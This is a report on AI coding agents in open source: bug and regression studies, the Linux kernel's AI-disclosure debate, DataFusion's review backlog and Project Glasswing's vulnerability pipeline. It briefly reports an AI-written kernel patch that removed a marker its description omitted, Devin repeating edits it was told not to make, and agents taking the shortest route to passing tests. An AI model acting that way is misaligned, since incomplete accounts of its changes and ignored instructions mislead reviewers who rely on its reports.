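| Study | What it counted | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Merged pull requests that SZZ blamed for a bug | Slightly fewer |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Human bug fixes directly after an agent's commit | 0.33 to 0.56 times the expected share |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits | 0.18 to 1.34 times |
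| Ferdous and colleagues | Potential breaking changes in bug fixes | 0.5 times |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Potential breaking changes in chores | 1.9 times |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Follow-up fixes within 30 days | 1.6 times the odds |
| CodeRabbit | Review comments per pull request | 1.7 times |
| *SWE-chat* | Scanner alerts in vibe-coded commits | 3.8 times |

The best evidence on merged changes comes from two studies, one by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues and one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, that compared agents and people in the same projects over the same periods. One study found slightly fewer bugs in agents' changes, while the other found that agents' changes received more follow-up fixes. I am inclined to trust the second finding more on faults that appear quickly, because the researchers checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change.

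 Its 30-day limit means that it can't settle what happens later.

Neither study compared agents and people on the same tasks. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents worked most often on documentation, updates to outside software, and tests. Such changes rarely break a program, so they lower the agents' average. Suppose that documentation changes never introduce bugs, and that other changes introduce them 10% of the time when people write them and 12% when agents do. If 40% of the agents' pull requests and 20% of people's are documentation, the overall rates are:

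```text
Agents:  60% × 12% = 7.2%
People:  80% × 10% = 8.0%
```

The agents look safer even though their code is more likely to introduce a bug.

The tasks agents do can also make their results look worse. By AIDev's labels, 43.0% of agent pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of human ones, and new features may need more follow-up fixes. The mix depends on how people use the agent as well. Khosravani and Mockus found that features made up 45% of Devin's labelled pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

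Missing labels are another problem. When Khosravani and Mockus searched for Claude Code by its account alone, they found 28,154 commits. Searching also for the signatures it leaves in commit messages raised the total to 850,157. They found Cursor's settings files in 28,909 projects but could not trace any commits to Cursor. Any group of supposedly human changes therefore probably includes some that an AI wrote.

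Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 pull requests, about one in six, from AIDev's human sample because bots or AI agents had created them. Mislabelling agent work as human makes the two groups look more alike. If agents caused 1.6 times as many faults per change as people, but had written 30% of the changes labelled human, the measured ratio would be about 1.4.

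Counting pull requests also picks up different agents than counting commits. Codex opened 814,522 of the pull requests in AIDev but left only 843 traceable commits in the October 2025 census, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. AIDev therefore provides little evidence about how people use Claude Code, and the census provides almost none about Codex.

Finally, short observation windows miss faults that are found later in both groups. This distorts the comparison only if one group's faults are found sooner, which could happen if people watch agents' changes more closely or ask agents for corrections immediately. AIDev's pull requests end in July 2025, so most of these results describe agents that are now well over a year old.

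### How much review the merged changes had

Bug rates after merging also depend on what maintainers rejected. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 77% of agent pull requests and about 85% of human ones, so stricter filtering may have hidden a higher defect rate among the agents' submissions.

Projects reject pull requests for many reasons. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues of 717 agent pull requests, in which only 35.7% of rejections were because the agent had failed at its task. If the same share applied to the Python projects, which rejected 23% of agent pull requests, then they rejected about 8% of all agent pull requests because the agent had failed. The two samples differ, so this is only a rough estimate.

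The filtering argument also depends on somebody having checked the changes. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. AI tools were the only reviewers of another 22.7%, so 84% had no recorded review by a person. These figures include both merged and rejected pull requests.

The picture changes in projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with people:

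| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these shared projects, people took part in reviews of agent and human pull requests about equally often. The low overall figure for agents therefore seems to come mainly from projects that record little human review, not from reviewers ignoring agents' work in particular.

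Someone may have read a pull request even if it has no recorded review. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, and the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it. Automated tests may also have stopped faulty changes. But most of the agent pull requests had no written human review, so low bug rates after merging are weak evidence that human reviewers are catching the agents' mistakes.

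When people review agents' work, they often spend part of the time giving instructions. In the shared projects, 25.9% of people's comments on agent pull requests told an AI tool what to do, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a maintainer who told Devin, "Don't edit this file at all", and had to repeat the request because the next version still contained some of the edits. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code.

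Leaked passwords and access keys indicate more directly how much gets through. Sakib and colleagues found 74 genuine leaks in the agent pull requests they examined. People had introduced 67.6% of them by adding their own changes to the agents' work. Only 14 of the 74 prompted a warning before the project accepted the change, all from automatic tools. The researchers list the other 60 as "silently removed", so people may have noticed some of them without leaving a comment.

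## The Linux kernel under a flood of AI-assisted fixes

The Linux kernel ought to be a better place than GitHub to measure how often AI patches cause regressions. A named person takes responsibility for every kernel patch, and developers routinely record which earlier commit caused the bug they are fixing. For part of 2026, the project also asked contributors to label AI-assisted patches. But most seem to have ignored the request, and in October the leading maintainers agreed to drop it.

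### How a patch reaches users

The kernel is divided into subsystems, such as networking and memory management, each with its own maintainers. A script lists the maintainers of the files a patch changes, and the developer emails the patch to them and to a public mailing list. Anyone on the list can comment, and the developer may have to revise the patch several times. A maintainer who accepts it adds it to the subsystem's own copy of the code. A test version called linux-next combines these copies so that clashes between subsystems show up early.

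Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, collects the changes that maintainers have accepted during a "merge window" of about two weeks. He then publishes a test version, or release candidate (rc1, rc2 and so on), roughly every week, mainly for fixing bugs. After seven or eight of them he releases the new version, and the next merge window opens. Torvalds can't read every patch, so he relies on the maintainers to check them.

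Many users run older versions, so another group of maintainers copies fixes back ("backports" them) to the stable kernels. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports a talk in which the kernel developer Sasha Levin said this meant reviewing around 100 patches every day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable. Levin's selection tool, AUTOSEL, has several AI models vote on each patch and refers the likely ones to a person. AI therefore helps choose which fixes reach older kernels, as well as writing some of them.

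A backport can go wrong because the original patch was faulty, like the one grsecurity traced into all the stable kernels, or because a sound patch depends on another change that the older kernel doesn't have.

The "Fixes:" tag is part of the message that accompanies a fix. If the page-count bug described earlier had been in the kernel, that message might have read:

```text
reports: restore the last page of long reports

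Round the page count up, so that 120 lines take three pages.

Fixes: 8c41d7e90b52 ("reports: simplify page count")
Signed-off-by: Ana Example <ana@example.org>
```

Linux kernel documentation asks developers who fix a bug from an earlier commit to add a `Fixes:` tag with the first 12 characters of that commit's ID and its one-line summary. The tag helps maintainers work out which older kernels need the fix. If the faulty commit first appeared in version 6.12, kernels from 6.12 onwards need the fix, and older ones need it only if somebody backported the faulty commit to them.

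According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, the "Fixes:" tag took its current form in 2013. Version 6.0 contained 2,784 commits with the tag, and 2,112 of them (76%) referenced a commit from an earlier release.

Like SZZ, the tag covers bugs that aren't regressions. Subsystems also handle fixes differently. In a reader's comment on LWN titled *Fixes tags in networking*, error27 (2025) explains that networking began requiring the tag before other subsystems did. Many other subsystems now fold a late fix into the original commit before sending it to Torvalds, which removes the mistake from the history. Networking doesn't, so its record looks worse than that of a subsystem with equally faulty patches.

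### An AI patch under Sasha Levin's name

Levin told the same audience in June 2025 that an AI model had written an entire patch credited to him, including the description. He had reviewed and tested it, and it became part of version 6.15. The patch changed some code for tracing, which records what the kernel is doing. It replaced a home-made hash table (a structure for looking things up quickly) with the kernel's standard one. The main lines were:

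```diff
-#define EVENT_HASHSIZE  128
+#define EVENT_HASH_BITS 7

-static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;
+static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

Levin presented it as an example of what AI does well. The standard table takes its size as an exponent of two, and the model correctly changed 128 to 7. It also removed a later operation that the new table made unnecessary.

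But the patch also removed the marker `__read_mostly`, and the description didn't mention it. The marker groups a variable in memory with others that rarely change. Processors load memory in small blocks, and when one core writes to a block, the other cores have to load it again. Keeping rarely changed data away from data that changes often avoids some of this reloading.

The maintainer who had accepted the patch, nevets (2025), wrote on LWN in *ReviewGPT* that he had missed the removal "because I thought Sasha had written it", and that Levin would not have dropped the marker without saying so. He first thought the removal was a bug, because the table hardly changes once the kernel has started. He then decided that the marker could probably go, since the table is used only for printing traces, where speed doesn't matter much, but he still thought the removal belonged in a separate patch.

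The patch therefore probably did no harm, and calling it a regression would be a stretch. But the review failed to catch the deleted marker, even though it was plainly visible in a short diff. The maintainer assumed that anything surprising would be mentioned, which is a reasonable expectation of a careful colleague but a less safe one of an AI model.

The maintainer's check of the patch depended on who he thought the author was, which suggests that disclosing the AI's role matters. One reader of Corbet's article argued more broadly that reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes people make in good faith and may overlook the different mistakes that AI makes. Other readers saw no need for Levin to have disclosed the AI's role, and one of them argued that only the correctness of a patch matters and that reviews exist to check it.

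But disclosure might not have been enough. Levin knew where the patch came from and reviewed it himself, and he either missed the change or didn't think it worth mentioning. The credit also matters after a patch is merged. If this one had caused a bug, a "Fixes:" tag would have pointed to a commit credited to Levin, and a researcher could not have learned from the commit that AI was involved.

### The argument over labels

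Levin's talk surprised several kernel developers, and by August they were debating what contributors should disclose. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports several reasons for labeling AI-assisted patches in the commit itself. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind these tools.) Kees Cook thought a label would help if the project ever needed to find every patch from a particular tool. Steve Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs a tool introduced. Laurent Pinchart mentioned copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information matters only during review, so recording it permanently "is just free advertising".

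The supporters of a label won at first. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* describes the resulting rules, which shipped with version 7.0. Patches made with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model, such as "Claude:claude-3-opus", the example in the draft rules. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review everything the AI produced and take responsibility for it.

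The Linux kernel documentation also includes a *coding assistants* guide for AI tools. It tells them to build and test each fix, discard any that don't work, and add both a "Fixes:" and an "Assisted-by" tag. If they could not test a fix, they should say so.

Few people used the label. In July 2026, Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in 7.2-rc1, about 5% of the commits in that release candidate. The share had reached 10% (1,884 of 18,533) by the seventh release candidate of 7.3, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Even if he is right, the share of AI-assisted patches could be much lower, since contributors may use AI for only some of their patches.

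Maintainers disagreed about whether to keep a label that people applied so inconsistently. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads work on the stable kernels, wanted it as a "signal" that he should review a patch as AI work, and he said in the July discussion that it was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. In a message that Pinchart (2026) quotes, Lorenzo Stoakes asked whether a rule becomes worthless because some people break it, since people break every rule the kernel has.

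Hildenbrand (2026) replied that the tag didn't help much in his daily work. He couldn't tell whether a contributor had used AI if the tag was missing, and even when it was present, he didn't know whether a model had written the whole patch or only corrected the English in its description. Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" to stop advertising particular products. At least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches, so the commit history might not show AI use even when the contributor had followed the rule.

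About 30 leading developers agreed to drop the rule requiring a tag on AI-assisted patches at the annual Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. Corbet had argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Torvalds worried that many people were ashamed to admit using AI and that a compulsory tag might discourage them from using the tools at all. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping.

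Levin, whose undisclosed patch had started the debate, posted the change to the rules the next day. Pinchart objected that the kernel still needed to set expectations for AI use, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds answered sarcastically that Pinchart should give up compilers and write in assembly language. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that Torvalds thinks what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they used. Kroah-Hartman now also supported removing the tag. The project had not yet merged Levin's change when Linuxiac published its report on 16 October.

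Despite the decision, the kernel project still asks contributors, in a separate document, to say when they have used tools to generate code. Summit participants suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. That would give reviewers what they need, but Git doesn't store cover letters automatically, and single patches often don't have one. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the change, complains that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code was responsible.

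This is a fair criticism, though the old tag was already unreliable. Only 10% of patches carried it, and its absence never meant that a person had written the code, so reviewers lose little without it. The loss is greater for researchers, because the tag was the only label of its kind in the kernel's permanent history.

### Why there is no regression rate

Nobody appears to have published a regression rate for AI-assisted kernel patches. A first attempt would be easy to make with the labels that exist:

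```text
1. List the labelled commits in version 7.3:
   git log --no-merges --grep='^Assisted-by:' v7.2..v7.3

2. For each of them, find later commits that blame it:
   git log --grep='^Fixes: 8c41d7e90b52' v7.2..master
```

Someone would then have to read the results to separate regressions from bugs in new features, add any labelled commits that the project had reverted, and do the same for unlabelled commits. The 1,884 labelled commits are a large enough sample to be useful. If 3.9% of them caused a regression, the rate Xiao and colleagues found for earlier regression fixes, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points.

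The trouble is the comparison group, which contains unlabelled AI work, as AIDev's human sample did, and probably much more of it. Suppose that AI-assisted patches cause regressions 6% of the time and other patches 4% of the time. Suppose also that AI helped with 60% of all patches, but that only 10% of all patches carry the label. (All of these figures except the last are invented.) Out of every 100 patches, the 90 without a label would then include 50 that AI had helped with:

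```text
Labelled patches:    6%
Unlabelled patches:  (50 × 6% + 40 × 4%) / 90 = 5.1%
```

The measured gap of 0.9 points would be smaller than the margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the study would probably show no clear difference even though AI-assisted patches were 50% more likely to break something.

Contributors who follow the labelling rule may also be more careful than those who don't, which would make AI-assisted patches look safer than they are. It is also too early to count regressions, because version 7.3 had been out for less than two months by the start of December 2026, and in version 6.0 about three quarters of the commits with "Fixes:" tags repaired bugs from earlier releases.

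Comparing the whole kernel before and after AI tools became common would avoid the need for labels, but the results would be skewed because AI is also finding many more bugs, including old ones in code that people wrote. If reviewers using AI find twice as many of the bugs in every patch, the share of patches later named in a "Fixes:" tag will rise sharply even if the patches are as good as before.

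To measure the regression rate reliably, researchers would need a random sample of patches from each subsystem, and the patch authors would have to tell them in confidence how they had used AI. The researchers would then follow each patch for at least a year and compare AI-assisted patches with others of the same kind and size in the same subsystem. They could check the "Fixes:" tags against reverts and reports collected by the kernel's regression tracker. For backports, they would also need to know whether each fault was already in the original patch, because the backport caused only the faults that are new in the older kernel.

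### How many patches are arriving

The number of patches is better documented than their quality. The main counts are:

| Version | Period counted | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| 6.16 (July 2025) | Whole cycle | 14,639 |
| 7.2 (June 2026) | Merge window | 13,412 |
| 7.3 (October 2026) | Cycle up to rc7 | 18,533 |
| 7.4 (November 2026) | Merge window | 19,671 |

The figures for 6.16 come from Corbet's *Some 6.16 development statistics* (2025), those for 7.2 from LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*, those for 7.3 from Linux Stans, and those for 7.4 from Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). The first three leave out merge commits, which only join lines of work, but the 7.4 figure may include them. Even so, the growth is large. Before it was finished, version 7.3 already had 27% more changes than 6.16, and the 7.4 merge window alone brought in even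 more.

AI isn't the only reason the 7.4 merge window was so large. Rudra (2026) mentions in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* that people expect 7.4 to be the next long-term release, a version that receives fixes for years, so developers may have hurried to get their work into it. Automated edits with Coccinelle, an older tool that applies the same change throughout the code, also made up much of 7.4-rc1. These totals also combine fixes with new features.

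The release candidates are a better measure of fixes, because few other changes should go into them. In August, TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that Torvalds had called 7.2-rc7 part of a "new normal" of oversized candidates. He attributed the number of fixes to reviews by AI tools. The week before, he had called rc6 the biggest in years by number of commits.

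In September, Torvalds said that AI was easy to blame for the size of 7.3-rc2. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, points out that the "Assisted-by" tag could have settled the question. Even if everyone had used the tag, it would have settled the question only in part, because an "AI fix" may be a bug that AI found and a person repaired, a bug that a person found and AI repaired, or AI work from start to finish. The risk that the patch breaks something depends mostly on who wrote and checked the repair, but all three kinds take up reviewers' time.

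During the 7.3 merge window, the networking maintainers already described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by that work, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs*. The article adds that many of the fixes from AI agents were not very important. Even minor fixes need review and can break something.

### Has the flood peaked?

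Torvalds was more optimistic when he released 7.4-rc2 on 8 November. He wrote that "much of this was driven by various AI fixes" and that he would probably stop pointing it out, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports. He also relayed a claim from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF (the part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it), that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that fixes may be starting to catch up.

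If Starovoitov is right, the backlog of known BPF bugs is shrinking, but it would shrink even if many of the fixes were faulty. If each fix removes one bug and 3.9% of fixes introduce another, a thousand fixes leave 961 fewer bugs. If a quarter of the fixes introduced a new bug, roughly the regression rate of the unreviewed patches in 1Password's experiment, there would still be 750 fewer. Users might not be better off then, because some of the old bugs had never affected anyone, while a regression breaks something that people were using. Reports of the new bugs would also arrive later than the fixes that caused them, so the net reduction would look largest in the early months.

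Reviewers still have to read every fix, so a shrinking list of bugs doesn't mean less work for them. In the week after Torvalds's announcement, Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, said he was giving up part of his review work. In an email quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), he explained that AI-generated patch series had left him no time to review anything outside the areas he maintains. He told The Register that AI patches had appeared weekly, then daily, and then became "half of what I see in review".

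If the number of other patches stayed the same, that would mean his workload doubled. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying that AI "slop", or careless AI output, was already wasting too much time and that "we're only at the start of this". The maintainers of those other areas will still see the patches, but without an experienced second reader. His estimate of the AI share is a personal impression from one busy subsystem, but his departure from general review reduces review capacity whatever the exact share.

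The project is trying to increase its review capacity with an AI system called Sashiko. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that it has secured funding to use Meta's LLMs for this. LPAR quotes LWN's account of the October summit, where Torvalds said it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute code, after years in which Kroah-Hartman and others had taught them how. This would spare reviewers many patches from people who can't explain what their AI tool has written. But 310 of the 2,057 developers who worked on version 6.16 were first-time contributors, and the kernel will eventually need some of its newcomers to replace reviewers like Stoakes.

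## Review queues that outgrew their reviewers: DataFusion and Project Glasswing

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, ran short of reviewers in 2026, much as the Linux kernel did. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, counted about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. If all of that growth came after the start of September, the queue grew by about 30 pull requests a week.

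The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. On 3 September, one account opened 12 in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500. Lamb infers from this pace that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking. It's hard to see how anyone could have checked 12 changes to a database engine in three hours.

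In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, a post from October, Lamb (2026) writes that he used to think anyone who had learned enough about DataFusion to propose a change deserved a careful review. This worked while writing a change took more effort than reviewing it. Once that was no longer true, he often took weeks to get back to established contributors, and larger projects, such as improving the order in which DataFusion combines tables, made less progress than he wanted.

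### What the new rules did

DataFusion now limits contributors without write access (the right to change the project directly) to three open pull requests, not counting drafts, so they have to choose which changes matter most to them. But the limit applies to each account, so it doesn't cap the queue. Just 167 accounts with three pull requests each would fill a queue of 500, and the number of new accounts was rising fast. A contributor can also open another pull request as soon as a maintainer closes one.

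The maintainers also changed their AI policy to ask that agents open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and began closing pull requests that seemed to have none. A script now labels "prolific authors", who are probably putting little effort into each change. Maintainers close these authors' pull requests much sooner than before if nobody answers the review comments or if the answers are clearly unedited AI output. Lamb had always been reluctant to close people's pull requests, but decided that such contributors were in effect stealing his attention.

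Another change dealt with a separate queue for automatic tests. DataFusion used to test every pull request on computing capacity that it shares with other Apache projects. On some days in the autumn, a test took more than seven hours to start. The project now runs these tests in each contributor's fork (their own copy of the code), using their GitHub allowance. Waiting times on the main project fell back to minutes.

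That is the only change with a clear measured benefit, and it saved machine time, not reviewers' time. The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December, and Lamb didn't expect that to change, though it might have climbed even faster without the rules.

Lamb himself plans to give priority to changes from people who use the software, have contributed before, or have GitHub accounts more than a year old, and to changes that other contributors have approved. He admits that newcomers will find it harder to build the track record that would get their work reviewed.

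### When reviewers stop reading

A pull request can't cause a regression until it is merged, so the danger of a long queue is that reviewers start approving changes they don't understand. Lamb sees signs of this at DataFusion. He writes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests, seemingly because a coding agent has approved them, and that this has made the code worse. He now rechecks approved pull requests before they are merged and asks for changes much more often.

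In one case, this reduced a change from more than 1,200 lines to 191, with tests that made the new behaviour easy to see. In another, the author cut 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb repeatedly asked for an explanation in the author's own words. Such demands take some of the reviewer's time, but they make the author do more of the work and leave the next reader less to check.

Lamb's clearest example of faulty fixes involves subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Several contributors sent DataFusion patches that each added a special case for one more kind of subquery. According to Lamb, each patch led to several bugs that gave wrong results. In a database engine, a wrong result is worse than a crash because the user may not notice it. The maintainers stopped accepting such patches and are working on a general design instead.

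Like the fragile patches in 1Password's experiment, these patches handle the reported case but leave the underlying problem in place. Lamb's account doesn't establish how many of them an AI wrote, or whether the wrong results affected queries that used to work. He points out that human-written pull requests often treat symptoms too.

### Is DataFusion typical?

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. Respondents from these projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and the projects' maintainers worried most about burnout.

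The survey question combined AI-generated and poor-quality pull requests, though a pull request can be AI-generated and good. The survey therefore can't show what share of AI work is poor. It does suggest that having more reviewers doesn't protect large projects.

AI also helps with reviewing. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help vet what comes in, and respondents who use AI said it roughly halved their writing time and cut their review time by more than 40%. Suppose everyone used the time saved on writing to write more:

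```text
Amount of code written:     1 / 0.5   = 2.0 times as much
Review time per change:     1 − 0.4   = 0.6 times as long
Total review time needed:   2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as much
```

The reviewers' workload would rise by a fifth even with no new contributors, and DataFusion had many. These are people's own estimates, and the savings shrink on harder work. About one in five developers said AI slows them down on the most complex tasks.

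About a third of projects have a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten ban them. About a quarter of maintainers have no check for AI-assisted code. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, note that the hosting service GitHub has announced several ways for projects to limit outside contributions, and that Codeberg, a smaller service, has banned AI-generated contributions.

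Raskin and his co-authors searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI "slop" in the title or with a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 contributors. Of these, 62 were from January 2026 and 335 from July, the last month covered. Maintainers, bots or the contributors had closed 97.9% of the pull requests without merging them, half of those within about six hours.

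The 97.9% comes from a sample that contains only pull requests somebody had already called slop. Projects were unlikely to merge many of those, so the figure is not a rejection rate for AI work in general. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged 77% of agents' pull requests.

The reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing the pull requests also say little about regressions. These are some of the most common, and one pull request can have several:

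| Maintainers' reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| No value to the project | 92 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| No sign that the author had checked the change | 67 |
| Didn't fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

The study has no category specifically for patches that break something else. A maintainer who closes a pull request within hours because it duplicates another has no reason to look for regressions in it. Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, so these can have caused very few regressions directly. They did harm by taking up time that maintainers could have spent on other patches.

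The sample is also uneven. Two projects, the AI library Transformers and the Python tool Click, account for about 42% of it, and only 76 of the 10,000 repositories appear in it. But Raskin and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, because many projects use other labels or none. The study's search terms wouldn't match DataFusion's "Prolific Author" label, for example.

### A maintainer who welcomes AI fixes

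AI contributions have worked out better for SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows into apps. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, its maintainer, de Icaza (2026), estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI fixes were "fundamentally wrong", but they have improved over the past year, and most are now roughly right. He is grateful that users now send him detailed patches instead of complaints.

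Better models are probably one reason, but Lamb was reviewing AI patches in the same year and found it demoralising. Who sends the patches may matter more. De Icaza says that each pull request comes from a user who ran into a real problem, and Lamb wants to prioritise these users. DataFusion also gets patches from accounts that contribute to dozens of projects they may never have used.

Before de Icaza reads a patch line by line, he has both Claude and ChatGPT review it, at his own expense. If a contributor disappears after proposing an important fix, he finishes it himself. He warns that coding agents still tend to take the shortest route to passing a test without considering the rest of the library. His approach depends on having few enough patches to give each one this much attention, and he acknowledges that it would be harder in a large project with overstretched maintainers.

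He also gives an example of the harm strict rules can do. He offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix, already tested in production, and disclosed how he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements in its own copy of Godot, where they don't help anyone else. He argues that such rules punish people for being honest about their tools, a worry Torvalds also had about the kernel's label.

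Good contributions can overwhelm a project too. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, said in 2025 that AI slop was swamping its security reports. By April 2026, Zorz reports, he said the slop had stopped and curl was getting more and more "really good security reports", nearly all made with AI. But the volume kept growing. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article in German, curl decided that from 26 October it would accept low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports.

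### How a flaw in Project Glasswing becomes a fix

Some of curl's reports came from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which has a backlog of security flaws waiting to be fixed, whereas DataFusion's backlog is of proposed fixes waiting for review. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes counts of the results. These counts exclude flaws that its partners find and fix in their own products.

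A flaw passes through several stages before users are safe from it:

1. An AI model flags a possible flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Some reports skip this stage, often because maintainers have asked for everything at once.
3. The project's maintainers receive the report privately. They usually have 90 days before the finder publishes the details.
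4. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a patch, test and review it, and merge it.
5. They release a new version containing the patch. Older versions that people still use may need their own copy of it.
6. Users install the new version.

The counts for 2 November come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
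| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

At least 28,365 findings, or about 75%, had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step and says many confirmed bugs are unreported because nobody has had the capacity to report them.

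The next bottleneck is the maintainers, who had patched 12% of the findings reported to them. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the 90-day window, some projects had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

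The dashboard's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each. A project that fixed that many one at a time, at two weeks each, would need 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90-day window. A project can work on several at once, and minor flaws may take less time. But some projects received far more reports than the average, and many also receive reports from other people using AI.

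### Two counts of the fixes

The security company VulnCheck has been much more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, and that just 15 of those were new since September. The ledger had 7,349 entries in all. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

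```text
Marked fixed                      217
Reported, not marked fixed      4,866
Not yet reported                  193
Duplicates                      1,654
Withdrawn                         419
Total                           7,349
```

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of what Anthropic had reported, not 12%. KIberblick explains that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 have a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. The larger figure is the better estimate of how many were fixed. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, more than twice the 217, and projects often publish such a record along with a fix.

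Many of the reports were new, so even 12% may not be as low as it sounds. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between VulnCheck's September and November counts, so more than half of its entries were probably less than 90 days old. It is too early to tell how many of those flaws maintainers will fix in time.

VulnCheck also misread the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

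That explanation supports a different criticism, that maintainers may have had to identify duplicate reports themselves. In October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. In November, its figure for reports sent without outside review was only 3,225. Anthropic says such totals fell because it stopped counting the many duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. So maintainers had probably received well over a thousand reports that repeated another report or that Anthropic later withdrew. It takes time to work out that two differently worded reports describe the same bug.

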